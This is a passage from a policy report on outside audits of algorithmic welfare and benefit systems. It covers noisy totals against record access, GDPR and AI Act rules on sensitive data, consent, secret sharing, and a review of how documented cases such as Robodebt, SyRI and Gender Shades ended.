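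The likely cause is that their generator keeps only the strongest links between pairs of fields, so a weaker link, such as one between sex and income, can be lost. Yuan and Wang report that the results improve if the auditor tells the generator to preserve the link between group and outcome. But an auditor who knows in advance which link matters could ask for the totals instead, which are more accurate.

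### Totals first, records later

For a simple audit, protected totals can be better than a reduced set of real records, and they reveal less about each person. When the totals covered everyone and ε was 0.5, every result fell within the range from the audit of unaltered data, compared with 68% of results when the auditor had only 30% of the records. The Dutch human rights institute's comparison of childcare benefit checks needed only such totals.

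As in Amsterdam, though, totals can be used only for questions chosen in advance. If they show that the office flags people born abroad three times as often, the clinic will want to know whether the gap persists among people with the same savings and rent, and whether one field explains it. It would be sensible to publish noisy totals routinely, and to let an auditor work with the full records in a secure room when the totals show a gap that needs explaining. Zaccour and colleagues likewise recommend that totals complement access to individual records rather than replace it.

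The study covered a fairly easy task, in which models made yes-or-no predictions about two groups. The data included each person's race and the true outcome, which real auditors often lack. The researchers did not test risk scores or combinations of traits, such as race and sex, and suspect both would require more and better data. They also damaged the data in only one way at a time, whereas a real office might send a small sample that also has missing fields.

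### What EU law allows

The GDPR bans the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and a few other traits unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so an office can compare men and women without an exception. Place of birth is not on the list either, but it can suggest ethnic origin, so a cautious office might treat it as if it were listed.

The EU's AI Act contains an exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only the providers of high-risk systems. In its 2026 amendments, the European Union replaced that rule with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, unlike most of the high-risk rules, which the amendments postponed. The benefits office may now use claimants' ethnic origin to test its own program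 if it meets all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The office limits re-use of the data, replaces names with codes and uses state-of-the-art security.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the office documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The office deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
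- The office records why it needed the data.

The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues should help an office meet the first condition, because they show how badly synthetic data can perform.

The ban on sharing is the main obstacle for outsiders. The clinic neither provides nor uses the program, so it cannot rely on Article 4a, and the office cannot pass on sensitive records it holds under that article. The office also does not have to run the test, since the new permission for users of AI systems "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. It could probably still publish totals, because the ban concerns sensitive personal data, and a noisy count of 500 people does not identify anyone. An office therefore can't easily cite privacy law to withhold the totals as well as the records.

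In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the exception narrow, to allow such testing only where strictly necessary and within a clearly defined scope, according to the National Law Review. That limit makes sense for an office with power over the people in its files. But a clinic that wants individual records needs a different legal basis, such as the claimants' explicit consent, or help from an equality body with its own powers to demand data.

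### Consent and ethnicity data

Consent is valid under the GDPR only if people give it freely. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who have argued that job seekers may be unable to consent freely because they depend on the employer who is asking. Claimants are in a similar position when the office that pays part of their rent asks about their ethnicity. The clinic has less power over them, as long as it helps people whether or not they answer.

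Some people object to being asked their ethnicity, whoever asks. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (2025) describes the difficulties that many people from ethnic minorities have when a service asks this question. The categories may not match how they see themselves, and services can use the answers to stereotype them. According to the study, patchy data can also hinder work against discrimination. Refusing to answer may be safest for each person, but if most people refuse, the group loses the evidence it would need to prove unequal treatment.

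An auditor could guess personal traits such as race instead of asking people for them. Meta, for example, estimates users' race from their surname and postcode for its housing adverts. Imana and colleagues warn that such estimates can be highly inaccurate and may lead auditors to underestimate disparities. Guessing also takes away people's chance to refuse, so it does little to respect their objections.

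Another option is to collect the answers in a form that the office can't read. He and colleagues describe a method based on secret sharing. Suppose the code for a claimant's ethnic group is 1, and a computer picks the random number 37. The computer gives the office 1 + 37 = 38 and an independent organisation 1 − 37 = −36. Neither number reveals the code on its own, but their average is 1. The two organisations can then use multi-party computation to calculate the gap between groups without either reconstructing anyone's answer. The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used multi-party computation to measure pay gaps by sex and race without employers disclosing their pay data.

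In the version that He and colleagues describe, the independent organisation splits the answers itself, so people have to trust it not to keep them. Splitting them on the claimant's own phone would be safer. It is also unclear whether the ban on sharing in Article 4a would cover a number that is meaningless by itself.

People's willingness to take part matters as much as the mathematics. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing their data. When asked directly, respondents said the type of data and how it would be protected mattered most. When they chose between realistic schemes, the fairness goal and the payment, of up to $5, influenced their choices more. They trusted research centres more than companies to store the data. Surprisingly, they were more willing to share when a scheme asked for more information, perhaps because they thought this would make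 it more useful. The choices were hypothetical, so the survey can't show how many people would actually share their data.

### Keeping the records within the group

The clinic, the tenants' union and a migrants' association could also each keep their own members' sensitive records and share only counts. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested a similar arrangement with 20 simulated auditors who checked how a language model classified online comments. When the auditors' records differed strongly from one another, their estimates of the gap between groups varied so much that many pointed to the wrong group. Averaging these estimates did not help, but adding up the raw counts and calculating the gap from the totals did.

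The arrangement depends on honest members. The true gap was −0.23, but two dishonest auditors of the 22 could make it look acceptable, and three could reverse its direction. An office that disputed the result would ask how anyone had checked the counts, so the organisations should let an independent statistician inspect a random sample of files.

An audit can harm a group even if it perfectly protects each member's privacy. Figures on single parents' errors can be used against all single parents, including those who refused to take part. Such figures already worried a working group at the French family-benefit fund. Differential privacy can't prevent this harm because removing any one person's data would barely change the figures. Claimants' organisations therefore need a say in which traits an audit covers and how it presents the results. They should settle both before anyone sees the numbers,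 so that they can't hold back a finding just because it is unwelcome.

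## Does access lead to changes in the systems?

Suppose the clinic in the invented city gets its totals and shows that the office wrongly flags claimants born abroad three times as often as others. Before any claimant benefits, the clinic has to publish the finding or use it in a legal claim, and someone with power over the program, such as a minister or a judge, has to decide to act. The office then has to correct both the program and the decisions it has already made with it. People who lost money are compensated last, if at all.

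### Where the chain breaks

Access may not lead to changes if the documents contain too little detail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a scenario involving Avola, a system that applies legal rules for a municipality. The municipality's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before launch but doesn't describe them. A non-profit could get the assessment through an FOI request and still have no evidence of wrongdoing to take to court.

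Failures at the later steps between access and change are easier to count. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines what followed 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI-related harms and controversies. One incident can appear in several rows.

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
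| Legal action | 17% |
| A fine, prosecution or other penalty | 11% |
| A change to the system's design | 11% |
| A new law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| The end of a product or feature | 4% |

The incidents range from car crashes to deepfakes, so the figures don't show how often audits succeed. The repository also relies on news reports, which miss fixes made without publicity. A language model did most of the coding and agreed with human coders on 87% of actions, so the figure for a category as rare as compensation could be far off. But statements were so much more common than payments that coding errors are unlikely to explain all of the difference. Most fines go to the state rather than to the people harmed.

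*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns to end the use of an algorithm. In 24 of them, at least one organisation abandoned the algorithm, usually by its own choice. The sample consists of well-documented cases, so this share is not a success rate for such campaigns in general. Afterwards, most organisations did not revisit past decisions, and few paid compensation. When Oregon dropped a tool for screening child welfare calls, it apparently did not reopen the investigations it had already closed. Suppliers can also sell a rejected product elsewhere. After some cities dropped the predictive policing company PredPol, it kept contracts with dozens of others and changed its name.

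Owners of AI systems often resist before they concede anything. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found six kinds of response in 43 disputes: owners denied responsibility, played down the harm, disputed people's right to challenge them, praised the algorithm, kept it secret, or made small concessions slowly. In Idaho, the state claimed that its formula for home care budgets was a trade secret. The people affected argued instead that they had been denied a fair chance to contest their cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order to replace the formula. The state had still not fully introduced the replacement when Pi and colleagues wrote, although a settlement let people keep their original budgets.

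Four of the 43 disputes ended within a year. In each, the harm was obvious, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the system's owner had an easy alternative. British exam boards, for example, could replace an algorithm's grades with teachers' assessments. The hypothetical benefits office also has an easy alternative, because it could choose claimants at random. But its harm is less obvious, and access would help most by revealing it.

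### Testing the same systems again

The best-known attempt to measure what an audit changed concerns facial analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, was a black-box audit of products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, reports the results of repeating the test in August 2018 with two companies added that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

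For each product, the table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
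| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems within seven months, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they did. IBM's figures also show why outsiders should retest the systems. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the benchmark, but it counted only guesses made with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 17%.

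The audit probably contributed to the improvements, but the study's design can't show how much. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have started out worse and improved just as fast as the audited companies. General progress in the technology would also have reduced errors most for darker-skinned women, because the error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero. Kairos was also a flawed comparison because the researchers chose it partly for having publicly engaged with the first audit.

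A later test suggests that companies fix what auditors measure. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) used photographs of 80 celebrities to test products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. Earlier audits had named Microsoft and Amazon but had not covered Clarifai. The gap in guessing sex was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, which the earlier audits had not tested.

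Age is harder to predict, however, and the researchers estimated people's true ages partly from the dates of uploaded photographs, which may be wrong. Clarifai's gap on age was only 11 points, though it got age right only 55% of the time. The study is better evidence that a fix can be narrow than that the audits made it narrow. If the clinic publishes only a comparison by place of birth, it should also check sex and disability when the office announces an improvement.

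Some systems are hard to audit a second time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of the platform. Code for one audit was no longer available, and some audits had relied on topical videos that TikTok was unlikely to recommend years later. Even audits begun a few days apart could give different results because the popular content had changed. If a later audit of a platform like this gives a different result, the change may therefore have nothing to do with the first audit.

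### Which audits get a response?

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies and examples of audits by other kinds of organisation. It found that journalists' audits had the most impact, leading to lawsuits, action by regulators and the end of an algorithm for allocating donated livers. Civil society groups also often achieved change, frequently through the courts. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, and few of those studies demanded a specific change. Consultants' audits were hard to judge because much of their work is confidential.

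The comparison favours journalists somewhat, because Birhane and colleagues chose two prominent newsrooms, ProPublica and The Markup, but searched academic conferences far more widely. Their sample therefore included many obscure academic studies but no obscure newsrooms. Prominent journalists don't always bring about change either. Xiao and colleagues note that a McKinsey analytics system at New York's Rikers Island jail stayed in use even after ProPublica had exposed its problems.

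According to Birhane and colleagues, an audit is more likely to get a response if it names a system and states what the owner should do. That advice seems sound whoever does the audit. The clinic could ask the office to stop using the score by a set date and to repay any of the 560 wrongly flagged claimants who lost money. A request to "address bias" would be much easier for the office to agree to and then ignore.

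None of these studies shows that deeper access by itself leads to more change. Birhane and colleagues think that an audit's target and goals matter more than the details of how auditors carry it out. Johnson and colleagues, however, report that lack of access seriously hindered large audits, which were highly effective when critics managed to do them. Access seems to determine what outsiders can prove, while the owner's response depends more on courts, publicity and what the owner would lose by giving up the system.

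### When openness takes the place of a remedy

Some critics doubt that transparency should be the goal, partly because they worry that it shifts work onto individuals. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford pointed out that transparency expects people to find information about a system, interpret it and work out why it matters. A claimant who receives thirty coefficients in the post has to work out what they mean, while the office gives up nothing. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) adds that an explanation is not enough to contest a decision, and accepts that remedies for individuals cannot fix harms to a whole group.

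An audit can also make a bad system look respectable, which critics call "audit washing". *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), which examines audits of software that analyses DNA evidence, argues that a loosely written standard can contribute to the problem because an audit can meet it without achieving the standard's purpose. An audit can likewise comply with New York's hiring law and still reveal very little.

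The most fundamental objection is that an organisation may audit a system instead of deciding to stop using it. Trying to make a system fairer assumes that it should be used at all. Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that their own kind of audit could normalise harmful tasks, such as guessing people's sex, which excludes non-binary people however accurate the program is for everyone else. Benefit recipients in Amsterdam raised a similar objection to Smart Check. In France, La Quadrature du Net said that transparency "alone is not enough". The organisations challenging the family-benefit score welcomed the release of its code but still want the court to ban the score.

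Disclosure is not a remedy, as the critics say, but people who want a system stopped usually need evidence too. The French claimants, for example, are using CNAF's internal study to argue for a ban. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) cites the argument that people cannot correct a wrong decision if they can't see the data and reasoning behind it. *Beyond Explanation* likewise concludes that people need stronger rights to evidence, alongside structural reform.

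Disclosure has also led to compensation. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the Dutch student finance agency DUO gave outside auditors data and documents about its student-grant algorithm, and the audits showed that the algorithm had a discriminatory effect. A €61 million compensation plan followed for more than 10,000 students, an average of at most about €6,000 each. DUO cooperated with the auditors, but many owners of AI systems don't.

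Legislators can use the same audit results to support a technology or to restrict it. *Saving Face* reports that some proposals for regulating facial recognition would have used audit results as a condition for accreditation, and others as a condition for a moratorium. An affected group that opposes a system altogether should therefore state its opposition in the audit report. Otherwise, the system's owner can treat a smaller gap between groups as permission to continue.

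### Who pays?

According to Johnson and colleagues, the lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time, roughly a working year for one lawyer, to secure a settlement. Few tenants' unions could pay for that much work and expert help, so such cases depend on legal charities, foundations or lawyers who work for free.

Winning in court brings further costs. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights litigation, has granted Civio €25,000 for research following the BOSCO judgment. The grant covers only preparation for possible lawsuits. Vink (2026) explains in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio will find out which Spanish administrations are resisting the judgment and choose two or three cases that could go to court.

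Neither figure shows what the people affected received for their time. Audits can take many hours. In Missouri, legal-aid organisations and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed formula would affect 1,200 patients. At an hour per assessment, that would take 1,200 hours. In a smaller audit, paying participants may not be the main expense. If the clinic interviewed fifty claimants for three hours each at €20 an hour, it would pay them €3,000 in total.

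Pi and colleagues note that when an owner denies a harm, claimants and regulators have to spend time and money proving it. An owner with a legal department can wait, while a claimant may be living on a reduced benefit during the delay. If owners routinely published totals, some of this cost would shift to them, because the clinic would no longer have to pay experts to show that a gap exists.

### How the documented cases ended

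| Result | System | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | Robodebt | The government refunded people after conceding that a debt was unlawful |
| Withdrawn | Dutch childcare benefits | The government paid €30,000 to each falsely accused family |
| Withdrawn | SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system | A court ended its use on privacy grounds |
| Withdrawn | Rotterdam's welfare model | The city suspended it before reporters could test it |
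| Withdrawn | Sweden's model for parents' benefits | The agency dropped it during a regulator's inspection |
| Withdrawn | Amsterdam's Smart Check | The city dropped it after its own pilot |
| Withdrawn | Arkansas's home care formula | Three plaintiffs received $460,000, and hundreds of others got nothing |
| Withdrawn | Britain's A-level grading algorithm | Exam boards reissued the grades |
| Altered | Facial analysis by IBM, Microsoft and Face++ | The companies reduced the gaps that the audit had measured |
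| Altered | Houston's teacher ratings | The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores nobody could verify |
| Altered | Idaho's home care formula | The state has been slow to introduce the replacement |
| Defended | The French family-benefit score | CNAF introduced a new model and is still defending the scoring in court |
| Defended | Uber's automated decisions about drivers | Uber said it would appeal against its €825 million fine |
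| Unchanged | Takaful, Jordan's cash assistance algorithm | It was still in use in 2024 |
| Unchanged | McKinsey's system at Rikers Island | It stayed in use after journalists had exposed its problems |

Most cases in the table are withdrawals, partly because withdrawals attract researchers and reporters. Outside access did not cause the withdrawals in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. BOSCO is not in the table because the Spanish judgment gave Civio a right to the code but did not order the ministry to correct the program or pay anyone it had wrongly refused.
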